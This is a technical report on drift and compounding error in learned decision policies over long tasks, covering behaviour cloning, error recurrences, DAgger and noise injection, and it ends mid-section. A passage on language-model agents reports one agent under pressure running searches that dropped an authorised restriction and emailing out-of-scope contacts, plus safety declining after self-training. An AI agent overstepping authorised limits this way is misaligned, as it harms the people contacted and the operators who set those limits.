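# Drift in learned decision policies over long tasks, and methods for bounding it

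## What drift is and what it means to bound it

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what a system currently observes or remembers. A learned policy is trained on data rather than written by hand. Robots, driver-assistance systems and software agents built on language models all use learned policies, and they apply them many times in a row. Drift is a gradual departure from the requested behaviour, either during one long task or over repeated retraining. Each decision may be only slightly wrong, and the effect depends on whether the small errors fade, add up, or lead to situations where the next errors are larger.

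### A car in its lane

The example of a car that must stay in its lane introduces most of the vocabulary. Ten times a second, the policy receives camera images and returns a steering command. The state is everything that determines what happens next: the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, the curve ahead, and the other traffic. The specification is the behaviour the designers want, usually given here as recordings of human drivers for the policy to imitate. The horizon, written H, is the number of decisions in the task, so a ten-minute trip at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task and not of the system attempting it, so a better driver would have the same horizon for the same trip.

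The simplest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning, which means collecting the images and the human's steering, then fitting the policy to reproduce the steering from the images. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. That assumption holds for an image classifier, but it fails here because each steering command moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, attributes the problem to the training loss, which scores the policy on the states the expert visited, although the policy will later face states that depend on its own earlier actions.

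Suppose the car ends up 20 centimetres to the right of where a human would be. Human drivers are rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few images from it and few examples of steering back, and the policy has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, the car moves further right, where the recordings contain even fewer examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this loop and adds that the first deviation need not come from the policy, because the same action can have different outcomes and the human demonstrations have faults. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Pomerleau, who wrote in 1988 about a neural network that steered a vehicle, with suggesting that a learner also needs a policy for recovering from mistakes. The problem is now usually called compounding error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning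 when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines it as the gap between the policy's error when it runs and its error on the expert's data, with the first typically larger by a factor that depends on H.

In control engineering, a system acts in closed loop when each action follows a fresh observation, and in open loop when it carries out several actions without looking again. A driver who shuts their eyes for three seconds and follows a plan is steering in open loop. The driving literature applies these terms to tests, in a slightly different sense. An open-loop test plays back recorded human drives and compares the policy's output with the human's at every moment. The policy gets fresh images, but they come from the human's drive, so the policy's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so its mistakes affect the images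 it gets later.

The two kinds of test can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at the driver-assistance company comma.ai compared a policy that learned only from human recordings with two that practised in simulators, where they received corrections in situations their own steering had caused. On 1,500 held-out segments of recorded driving, the recordings-only policy had the lowest average error in its predicted path, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. Each policy then drove in a separate simulator, starting slightly out of position on straights and bends, and had to settle into the lane position a human would take. The two policies with simulator practice passed all 24 of these scenarios, while the recordings-only policy passed 5.

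A later result on openpilot is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a newer openpilot model to follow set routes and tried many variations of the training. Longer training on human recordings gave the lowest open-loop position error in its family of variants, but it also added the most at-fault collisions and road departures. However, the overall driving score did not change measurably, and most of these variants were trained only once.

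Tests on recordings can still help predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results from two driving benchmarks and finds, for the eight methods with complete figures, a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop driving and a composite open-loop score that counts progress and collisions. Earlier work had found no reliable correlation for plain distance from the human's path. Eight methods is a small sample, however, and some of them ranked differently on the two measures. Closed-loop failures can also have causes other than compounding error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists details of the low-level controller among the reasons the two kinds of test disagree. For example, when Gao and colleagues passed the policy's plan straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32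 of 433 scenes. When they put their own speed-control layer in between, it spun in none.

### The recurrence

Most of the reasoning about drift fits into a one-line model. Let e(t) be the deviation at step t, for instance the distance in metres between the car and the place where a human would have it. Then

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + c

Here c is the new error the policy adds at each step, and a is the factor that multiplies the existing deviation. When a is below 1, each step removes a fraction 1 − a of the existing deviation, and this fraction is the correction rate.

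Starting from zero, the deviation after t steps is c·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)). If a is below 1, the sum can never exceed 1/(1 − a), so the deviation levels off at c/(1 − a). If a equals 1, the deviation is simply c·t. If a is above 1, it is c·(a^t − 1)/(a − 1), which grows exponentially. With c = 0.01, one centimetre of new error per step, the three cases come out like this:

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
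|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 2.09 m | 26.1 m |

The per-step error is the same in all three rows. After ten steps, or one second of driving, the rows differ by only a few centimetres, and a short trial would hardly distinguish them. After a hundred steps, one car is ten centimetres off, another has its wheels over the line, and the third is 26 metres away, though the formula stops describing a car on a road well before that point. Halving the per-step error c halves every number in the table, but with a = 1.05 it delays the car from reaching 26 metres by only about 14 steps.

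This also explains the odd result at comma.ai. A test on recordings measures something close to c but gives little information about a, because a depends on how the policy steers when the car is already out of position, which is rare in the recordings. To test directly whether a is below 1, one can start the car slightly out of position and watch whether it returns.

Control theory has a more careful version of the same idea. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a notion called incremental stability, which requires that two nearby trajectories move together again. Write x and x′ for the states on two trajectories and u and u′ for the actions. The system is incrementally stable if, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1,

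‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. This is the recurrence written out in full, with ρ in the place of a and the differences between actions in the place of c. The initial gap fades, and so does the effect of each wrong action, the older ones most. The constant C leaves room for a deviation to grow for a while before it shrinks. If no action is ever wrong by more than c, the deviation eventually stays below about C·c/(1 − ρ).

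The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system is stable when the expert drives, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee stability when an imitator drives. A bad imitator's action errors can grow as the car moves off course, so that c is no longer constant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the total can then become exponential in H, even when the car and the expert are both stable.

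The simple recurrence also assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. If the errors fell randomly to the left and right, the middle row would end at a typical deviation of about ten centimetres instead of a metre. A real policy also probably has no single value of a. It may steer back reliably from ten centimetres, where the human recordings include some examples, but fail at eighty, where they include none, so a single gust of wind can change which row of the table applies.

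### Kinds of drift

All of this happens within a single run, while the policy stays the same. Language-model agents, which work through a task by calling software tools and reading the results, also drift within a run, but their drift is harder to measure because there is no equivalent of a lane from which to measure deviation. An agent can depart from its assigned objective, which researchers call goal drift, or act on a stale or wrong record of the situation, which is called state drift. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes state drift as a lasting divergence between the agent's written picture of its environment and the environment itself. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses other categories, namely semantic, coordination and behavioural drift, but bases them on projected cases rather than observed ones.

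A policy can also drift across updates, even while every individual run looks acceptable. Each step is then a round of training, and the deviation is the distance between the current policy and the version originally tested. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026), on fine-tuning robot policies, tracks both the net distance from the starting policy and the total length of the path of updates. These can differ because a policy can change a lot along the way and still finish near where it began. The same recurrence applies, and a cap on the size of each update, with nothing pulling the policy back, corresponds to a = 1. In one setting where every update reached the cap, drift depended only on the number and direction of the updates. A penalty for distance from the starting policy would make a less than 1.

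Training on harmless-looking data can still cause this kind of drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which studies agents that revise their own model, memory and tools, reports that a model's safety declined after it trained on its own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

In machine learning more broadly, "drift" most often means that the world changes and a fixed policy goes out of date. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the mapping from inputs to correct outputs. For example, if a country switched to driving on the left, every lane-keeping policy used there would become wrong, even though the policies themselves had not changed. This report does not cover concept drift, because the policy's actions do not cause it and bounding those actions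 does not fix it.

### What a bound can apply to

"Bounded state evolution" describes any method that keeps the state, or its distance from some reference, within a stated limit over time. It is not the name of an established method, and the techniques that fit the description come from largely unrelated fields.

The limit can apply to the trajectory, for example by keeping the car within half a metre of its reference path or a robot arm out of a marked zone. It can apply to memory, meaning whatever an agent carries from one step to the next, by restricting how much text the agent keeps or which records it may overwrite. It can also apply to the change in the policy between one version and the next. Limiting one of these does not limit the others. A memory of fixed size can hold a wrong fact for a thousand steps, and a policy that never strays from its tested version will still leave the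 road if the tested version had *a* above 1. A small change in the policy can also cause a large change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues changed the weights of the openpilot model by 3.9 per cent and added a small module that reads the route, and its score on their 433 test scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907. The small size of the weight change did not ensure that the score would rise rather than fall.

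A bound on deviation is different from compliance with the specification. The difference is often hard to see in lane keeping, because staying near the reference path is most of what we ask of the car. If we add a guard rail one metre from that path in the earlier case a = 1.05, the car stays within a one-metre bound throughout, but it reaches the rail at step 37 and scrapes along it for the remaining 63 steps.

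*Bounded Local Generator Classes for Deterministic State Evolution* (Martin, 2026), the published title closest to "bounded state evolution", sets out the mathematics of a memory system in which each stored item has a list of numbers as its state. A projection after every update keeps that list inside a ball of radius one. Martin, an independent researcher, is explicit that little else follows from this. One update can magnify the difference between two states by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where η is the step size and L measures how sensitive the update rule is to its inputs. That factor is generally above one, so the proof does not guarantee that nearby states converge. The fixed size of the state also does not guarantee that it preserves the right information about the past.

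A policy can satisfy many bounds by standing still. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop driving benchmark, the unmodified openpilot model had the best collision score of the seven models that Gao and colleagues compared (0.819), but it completed only about a fifth of the route. It often stalled, and a stalled car has few collisions. After their training, the collision score fell slightly to 0.771, while route completion rose from 0.217 to 0.535.

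With a language-model agent, it may not be obvious which deviation to bound. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that selects and emails business contacts under sustained pressure. In all fifteen runs, the agent issued at least one search that dropped an authorised restriction, in the worst case admitting 213 ineligible people, but it contacted someone out of scope in only two runs. Doubling the number of pressuring messages raised that number to four, while leaving the purpose of the task vague, under the same pressure, raised it to thirteen. In the original fifteen runs, the agent would therefore have breached a limit on searches every time, but a limit on email recipients only twice.

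## How fast small errors grow with the length of the task

In the lane example, error is measured as a distance. Many policies instead choose from a list of actions, as when a chess program picks a move or a software agent picks a tool. Each choice either matches the expert's or doesn't, so the natural measure of error is the probability of a mismatch. Theorists studied this discrete case first, and their results range from no growth with the horizon H to growth with the square of H. With continuous actions such as steering angles, error grows exponentially with H in the worst case.

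### Independent errors

The simplest model gives every step the same chance p of being right, treats errors as independent of each other, and counts the task as failed after a single error. The probability of success is then

success = p^H

A policy that is right at 99 per cent of steps finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and a 500-step task with probability below 0.01. For an even chance of finishing, it must be right at 99.3 per cent of steps over 100 steps, and at 99.988 per cent over the 6,000 steps of the ten-minute car trip. The highest error rate that still gives an even chance over H steps is about 0.69/H, which halves whenever the task doubles in length.

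How often a policy completes a task depends heavily on how its errors are distributed, even when its accuracy per step is fixed at 99 per cent. A policy that misreads its instructions in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no other errors completes 99 per cent of its runs. A policy that always fails at the same one step of a 100-step task never completes it. If errors are instead independent, with a 1 per cent chance at each step, the policy has a 0.37 chance of finishing 100 steps. Noticing and repairing half of those errors before they do any harm raises that chance to 0.61.

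Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a widely observed problem in language models. It doesn't change the formula if p refers to steps before the first error, since that error already decides the outcome, but it matters when a run can still succeed after an error. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, so p^H is better used as a reference calculation than as a forecast.

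### One mistake that spoils the rest of the run

The independent-error model accounts only for whether a run failed. In many tasks it also matters how long the effects of an error last. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when these effects persist, the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate on the states the expert visits, meaning the share of those states where it would choose a different action. Now start the policy and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same random events. As long as the policy chooses the expert's actions, the two runs are identical. Let ε(t) be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t of the expert's run. The first disagreement then falls on step t with probability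 at most ε(t), because until that moment the policy is still in the expert's states. After it, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, where the training error gives no information. At worst it pays 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possible moments of the first mistake gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε(t)·(H − t + 1) ≤ H·Σ ε(t) = εH²

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε(t), so their sum is εH. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the extra cost is at most 10, compared with 100 for failing at every step. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is only 5.05. It reaches 10 only if the errors occur at the beginning, where they do damage for longest.

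The tutorial *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* gives a three-state example in which a small average error leads to a large expected cost. The expert takes the correct action in the first state, moves to the second and stays there at no cost. A wrong action in the first state leads to a trap, which adds a cost of 1 per step until the end. If a policy takes that wrong action with probability 0.1 and makes no errors in the second state, its average error over the 100 states the expert passes through is 0.001. But one run in ten incurs the full cost of 100, so the expected cost is 10.

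Mistakes can grow quadratically even without permanent traps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model is trained with the correct previous item as input, but in use its input is its own last output. If there are two symbols, and each error inverts everything after it until another error inverts it back, the expected number of mistakes is H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this is 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a model that always sees the correct previous item.

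The growth eventually stops being quadratic. In Kääriäinen's example, the share of wrong items levels off at one half. More generally, when H is larger than 1/ε, εH² exceeds the maximum possible cost H, so the bound still holds but is uninformative. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is useful only for tasks shorter than a thousand steps.

### When a mistake can be repaired

The quadratic bound covers the case where every mistake does damage until the end of the run. Ross and colleagues show that if each mistake adds at most u steps' worth of cost, the total extra cost is at most uεH. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and u = 3, this limit is 0.3, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

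The proof compares a series of runs in which the policy acts first and the expert then takes over until the end. The series starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert and moves the handover one step later each time, until the policy controls the whole run. Each move replaces one of the expert's actions with the policy's. The two actions differ with probability ε on average, and when they do, the total cost rises by at most u. The H moves therefore raise the expected total cost by at most uεH.

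The number u therefore measures how well the expert recovers from someone else's mistake. If a fraction a of the damage remains after each step under the expert's control, as in the recurrence for the car, then u is at most 1/(1 − a), and u = 3 corresponds to a = 2/3. In the trap example, even the expert cannot get out, so u equals H and the bound is again quadratic in H.

In the mixed runs, the policy reaches each state by its own actions, so ε must be its error rate on its own states, and a low error rate on the expert's recordings doesn't guarantee that this rate is low. Suppose the trap has an exit that the expert would take at once, and that the cost is the number of wrong actions. A single wrong action then adds u = 1 to the cost. The policy has still never seen the trap during training, so it may well stay inside. Its error rate on the expert's states is still 0.001, but if it stays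 in the trap, its error rate on its own states is 0.1, because one run in ten is wrong from beginning to end. The bound uεH is then 1 × 0.1 × 100, which is again 10. The expert's ability to recover helps little if the policy hasn't learned to do the same, so DAgger, the training method of Ross and colleagues, has the expert label the states that the policy itself reaches.

### The number of demonstrations

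These bounds start from a known error rate, but designers more directly control the number of recorded runs, n. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that behaviour cloning with a suitable training loss can need the same number of runs however long the task is.

The older analysis was pessimistic in two places. With n recorded runs, the error rate per step is of order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. This rate doesn't fall when the runs get longer, because decisions within one run are not independent samples. To convert the rate into lost reward, the analysis then multiplied it by H, the number of steps, and by R, the largest total reward a run can earn. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the loss grows as H²/n.

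Foster and colleagues kept the data and changed the loss. With the logarithmic loss, or log loss, a policy assigns a probability to every action, and its penalty at each step is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, this is the logarithm of one over the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits complete runs, and the guarantee applies to complete runs as well. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

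lost reward ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon H does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05, a thousand recorded runs and a reward of 1 for finishing the task, the bound is 0.14 whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The proof replaces the error rate per step with the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first departure. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's states to the policy's own without adding a factor of H.

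This is consistent with the trap example. A set of n recorded runs shows the correct first action n times, regardless of the run length H. If training leaves a chance of about 1/n of getting that action wrong, the average error rate ε on the expert's states is only 1/(nH), because the first state is one of H. Substituting this into εH² gives H/n, which is linear in H. The quadratic bound holds for a given error rate, but here the error rate falls as the runs get longer.

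This result holds only if one of the candidate policies is the expert's, the policy uses the same parameters at every step (as neural networks usually do), and the total reward stays within a fixed range. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the earlier rates apply again. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the loss becomes linear in H. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this linear rate in general, even one that consults the expert during training. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed for a fixed accuracy can grow as H² instead of H.

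They also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task and scaling the reward so that results at different lengths were comparable. The gap to the expert didn't grow with task length in either, and it shrank slightly in the game. The result was largely the same but less clear-cut in a simplified language-generation experiment.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it isn't. They measure the mismatch between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities the policies give to whole runs and is zero when those probabilities are identical. Even if some candidate's mismatch with the expert is at most ε², log-loss training can choose one whose mismatch is of order ε²H. A best available mismatch of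 0.01 could become something like 0.5 over fifty steps. A modified loss keeps the growth factor close to H, but no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better than order H. A method that considers whole runs could avoid the growth in principle, but they also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely.

Human demonstrations probably violate the condition for many robot policies. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could predict human actions on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. The model predicted an action best from the camera image from ten steps earlier, and less well from the current image. If the demonstrators had responded only to what the current image shows, the older image could not have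 contained more information about their action. A policy that sees only the current image may therefore be unable to represent how people chose their actions.

### Continuous actions

All of these discrete results depend on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time, which never happens with steering angles. If the human turned the wheel by 3.140 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.141, the imitation is excellent, but it counts as an error under exact matching. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner estimates a function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 1, from n exact samples. The typical distance between the estimate and the truth can be as small as about 1/n, yet the probability of an exact match is zero for every n. The error rate ε is then 1, so the bound εH² is larger than any cost the run could have. The log-loss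 guarantee also fails, because it requires the policy to reproduce the expert's exact actions with high probability.

The alternative is to measure errors as distances and ask whether the system shrinks them over time. Simchowitz and colleagues impose the incremental stability condition introduced with the recurrence, with the same constants C and ρ, in both open and closed loop. In open loop, the condition applies to the actions, so any two runs with the same sequence of actions converge. In closed loop, the expert chooses the actions, and the condition applies to disturbances added to them.

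If the learned policy also gave a stable closed loop, the extra cost would be at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − ρ) times the training error, with no further factor of H. Here L limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state, and the training error is the policy's distance from the expert's actions on the expert's states, summed over the run.

The difficulty is that a learner who doesn't know the system cannot check this. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the system is stable in open loop, the expert keeps it stable in closed loop, and both are smooth and deterministic. From n recorded runs, a learner can bring the training error down to order ε(n), a number that shrinks as n grows. Yet for every learning method that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family has an extra cost of at least

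constant × min{1.05^H·ε(n), 1/(M·L²)}

A simple policy in this sense depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. L limits the slope of its average response, and M limits the curvature. According to the tutorial on continuous cloning, a neural network that maps the current observation to an action and is trained on squared error usually fits this description. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data with full knowledge of the costs.

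1.05^H is about 131 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. If the training error falls in proportion to 1/n, the number of recordings must double for every 14 additional steps to offset this growth. The theorem does not imply that the cost keeps growing beyond the threshold set by the second term in the minimum.

### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

The core of the proof is a pair of small linear systems, A and B. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and so does the action, u₁ and u₂. With one choice of the paper's free parameter, system A changes at each step according to

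x₁ ← 1.25·x₁ + 0.375·x₂ + u₁
x₂ ← −0.375·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + u₂

and system B according to

x₁ ← −0.9375·x₁ + 0.375·x₂ + u₁
x₂ ← 0.5·x₂ + u₂

Both systems settle at zero if left undisturbed. In system A, this depends on the interaction between x₁ and x₂. On its own, x₁ would grow by a quarter at each step, but a positive x₁ lowers x₂, and a negative x₂ then brings x₁ back toward zero.

Each system has its own expert. Expert A plays u₁ = −1.25·x₁ − 0.375·x₂ and u₂ = 0.375·x₁. Expert B plays u₁ = 0.9375·x₁ − 0.375·x₂ and u₂ = 0. Under these actions, x₁ becomes zero in one step and x₂ halves in both systems, so the two systems behave identically.

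If every recording starts with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero throughout, and both experts apply u₁ = −0.375·x₂ and u₂ = 0. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, and the learner cannot determine from any number of them which system it is in. They also contain no example of how to respond when x₁ is not zero.

The learner must still act in that case. Close to zero, a smooth policy is approximately linear, so its first action is approximately u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.375·x₂ for some number a that the recordings don't determine. The second term cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, including the part that kept system A stable. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a in system A and by a − 0.9375 in system B.

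| Learner's response to x₁ | Factor per step in A | Factor per step in B |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1.25, as expert A | 0 | −2.19 |
| a = 0.9375, as expert B | 2.19 | 0 |
| a = 0, no response | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| a = −0.156, the best compromise | 1.09 | −1.09 |

A deviation dies out only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. In system A this requires a to be between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system B between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges don't overlap, so any value of a the learner chooses destabilises at least one system. Even with the best compromise, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.09 after 50 steps and 7.8 after 100.

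A learner can copy a linear expert perfectly from a few exact recordings, which would keep x₁ at zero. To create an initial deviation, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The expert lands exactly on zero after one step, but the learner only approximates the curve and misses by about ε(n) in the direction of x₁. The feedback then amplifies this error.

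A learner could also do nothing in response to x₂ instead of copying the demonstrated response, since both systems are stable when left alone. It would then avoid the exponential growth but no longer imitate the expert where the recordings are clear. For a smooth policy, the resulting imitation error is at least of order 1/(M·L²), which gives the threshold in the theorem.

### Policies that escape the theorem

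The restriction to simple policies is essential, as Simchowitz and colleagues show with an even smaller example. At each step, a single number x changes to either ρ·x + u or −ρ·x + u, where ρ is known and greater than 1 but the sign is unknown. A smooth deterministic policy is approximately linear near zero, so it will make one of the two cases worse. Several other kinds of policy succeed.

One policy alternates between u = −ρ·x and u = ρ·x. For either sign, one of these actions brings x to zero, and the other at most multiplies x by 2ρ first. A policy with memory can do better by inferring the sign from the first two states and responding correctly from then on. A non-smooth policy can choose the sign based on the size of x, switching between bands that get ever narrower towards zero. If it chooses wrongly, x grows into a band where the choice is right, and the whole episode ends within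 three steps.

A policy can also toss a coin at each step to choose between the same two responses. With probability one half, x becomes zero and stays there. Otherwise it grows by a factor of 2ρ. The average size of x still grows exponentially, because rare long runs of growth produce very large values. But if the cost of a failure is capped at 1, the average cost stays small. With ρ = 1.25 and an initial deviation of 0.001, the average cost never exceeds 0.005. The two responses move apart as x grows, so the noise depends on the state and the policy is not simple in the theorem's sense. For a broad class of smooth policies with richer randomness, the paper proves a weaker result. Under a version of the cost that gives more weight to rare large failures, the error either grows exponentially or at least falls more slowly with additional data than the training error does.

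These examples give one explanation for why two popular robotics techniques can help. Diffusion policies, which use a neural network to turn random noise into actions, can represent several distinct responses to the same state. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, interrupts the feedback between a deviation and the wrong response to it.

Rounding actions to a finite list, such as a fixed set of steering angles, makes exact matching possible again. But each action then has a rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that it doesn't if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change only gradually with the state. The loss is then at most of order H·√(log|Π|/n) + H²·q, where q is the rounding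 error. The rounding method also matters. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a learned rounding scheme is accurate on the expert's states but causes a large loss at almost every step once the policy runs. Evenly spaced bins are safer because two similar actions end up in the same bin or in neighbouring ones.

### Unstable systems and varied demonstrations

Unlike the system considered so far, many systems don't settle by themselves. A drone or a walking robot, for example, falls if its controller stops. For systems that need the expert's control to remain stable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that the extra cost is at least of order min{2^H·ε(n), 1}. An error of 0.001 can thus reach the maximum in about ten steps. This holds for any policy learned only from recordings, even if it uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching. The result requires the state to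 have enough dimensions, d, that the learner can't cover all the possibilities by trial and error. The requirement is H ≤ ½·e^(d/8), which for 100 steps means at least 43 dimensions.

The same paper also gives a positive result for recordings that cover a wider range of states. In the two-system example, the recordings all lie on the line x₁ = 0, so they contain no information about what to do beside it. The positive result assumes that the expert's states at each step after the first are spread out, with a probability density that changes only gradually. If the expert also keeps the system stable and both policies are smooth, ordinary behaviour cloning has an extra cost of order H·C²/(1 − ρ)² times the training error, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. The constant also grows with the dimension of the state. This result holds even if the system is unstable without the expert.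 One way to obtain such data is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording.

The proof bounds how far a run can stray from the expert's path. When the data are spread out, a small average error on the expert's states implies a small error on most of the states around them. If the policy differs from the expert by at most (1 − ρ)·r/C everywhere within a distance r of the expert's path, the run never leaves that neighbourhood. Its action errors are too small to push it out, and the expert's stability makes the effects of earlier errors fade. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the policy must be accurate to within 0.025 throughout the neighbourhood, not only on the path.

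### From the worst case to actual robots

These theorems are worst-case results. The lower bounds show that errors can grow exponentially on some problems, including some that look harmless, but not how common such problems are. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, yet its imitators did not get worse as the task got longer.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of the system from their proof, with slightly weaker instability. They trained each policy on 8,192 recorded runs and tested it for up to 32 steps, from 16 starting points with each of five training seeds. They measured the largest deviation along x₁, where the expert stays at zero. For ordinary behaviour cloning, this deviation grew rapidly with the number of steps. It also grew during training, while the error on held-out expert data kept falling, so a developer who watched only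 the held-out error would have missed the problem.

Diffusion policies reduced the deviation, as did adding noise in a way designed for imitation. Longer action chunks reduced it further and showed no exponential growth. Purely random actions did better on this measure than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate because the system is stable in open loop. Random actions are useless for imitation, and the measure ignored the other directions of the state. But the comparison confirms that feedback from the learned policy made the errors grow, since the system alone would have removed them.

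On more ordinary robot tasks, compounding error appears to be one problem among several. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compared how often policies should re-observe their surroundings when trained on different amounts of data. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding errors strongly influenced the best frequency, even when the expert's actions depended only on the current state. With more data, their influence weakened, and they mattered less than whether the expert's actions also depended on the past. This fits the theory, in which smaller training errors take longer to become large.

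The assumption that the system is stable may be the less realistic one. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how action errors grow or fade across twelve manipulation tasks from three benchmark suites. Errors clearly faded in few states. Among the states where Goyal could determine the direction, growth was common, and letting the policy observe again and replan seldom turned growth into clear decay. However, most of the growth came soon after the error, so measurements over a few steps can substantially overestimate how fast errors grow over longer periods.

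## Training and execution methods that stop errors from growing

In the recurrence e(t+1) = a·e(t) + c, fitting the expert's recordings more closely lowers c, the new error added at each step, but does little to lower a, the factor that multiplies existing error. Several methods aim to reduce a instead. DAgger and noise injection add examples of corrections to the training data, action chunking reduces how often the policy uses new observations, and contractive policies are structured so that different trajectories converge.

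### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, starts from an ordinary cloned policy. The designers run this policy, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state the policy reached. The designers add these examples to the original recordings, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell posted the method as a preprint in 2010 and published it in 2011. Some later papers credit it to an earlier 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, which proposed different algorithms.

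If the lane-keeping car drifts 20 centimetres to the right, a human labels the images from that position with the steering that would bring it back. The next policy is trained on these labels, and if it makes a new kind of mistake, the following round adds labels for that too. The deviation stops growing once the policy is accurate in the states it reaches, which is the condition for the bound uεH. Comma.ai used the same idea in its simulator training.

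Besides recordings, DAgger needs an expert who is available after every round, and someone must run policies that still make mistakes, which can be dangerous on a real machine. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, labelling the states that follow it doesn't help. People also find it hard to say how they would steer while the policy is steering. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a variant in which a person watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. The training data then include the person's correction.

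### Noise during the demonstrations

Noise injection provides similar examples without running the learned policy. While the expert demonstrates the task, the system adds a small random disturbance to each action before executing it. The expert sees the result and corrects it. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one. In the car example, random nudges to the wheel would occasionally push the car out of position, and the recordings would show the driver steering back.

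Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential growth even when the system is unstable without the expert's control. In their version, half of the recordings are undisturbed and the other half contain noise of size σ. They measure the total error by adding up the squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's, in states and actions, with each step capped at 1. The theorem then gives

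total error ≤ K·(H/σ²)·(imitation error on the mixed recordings)

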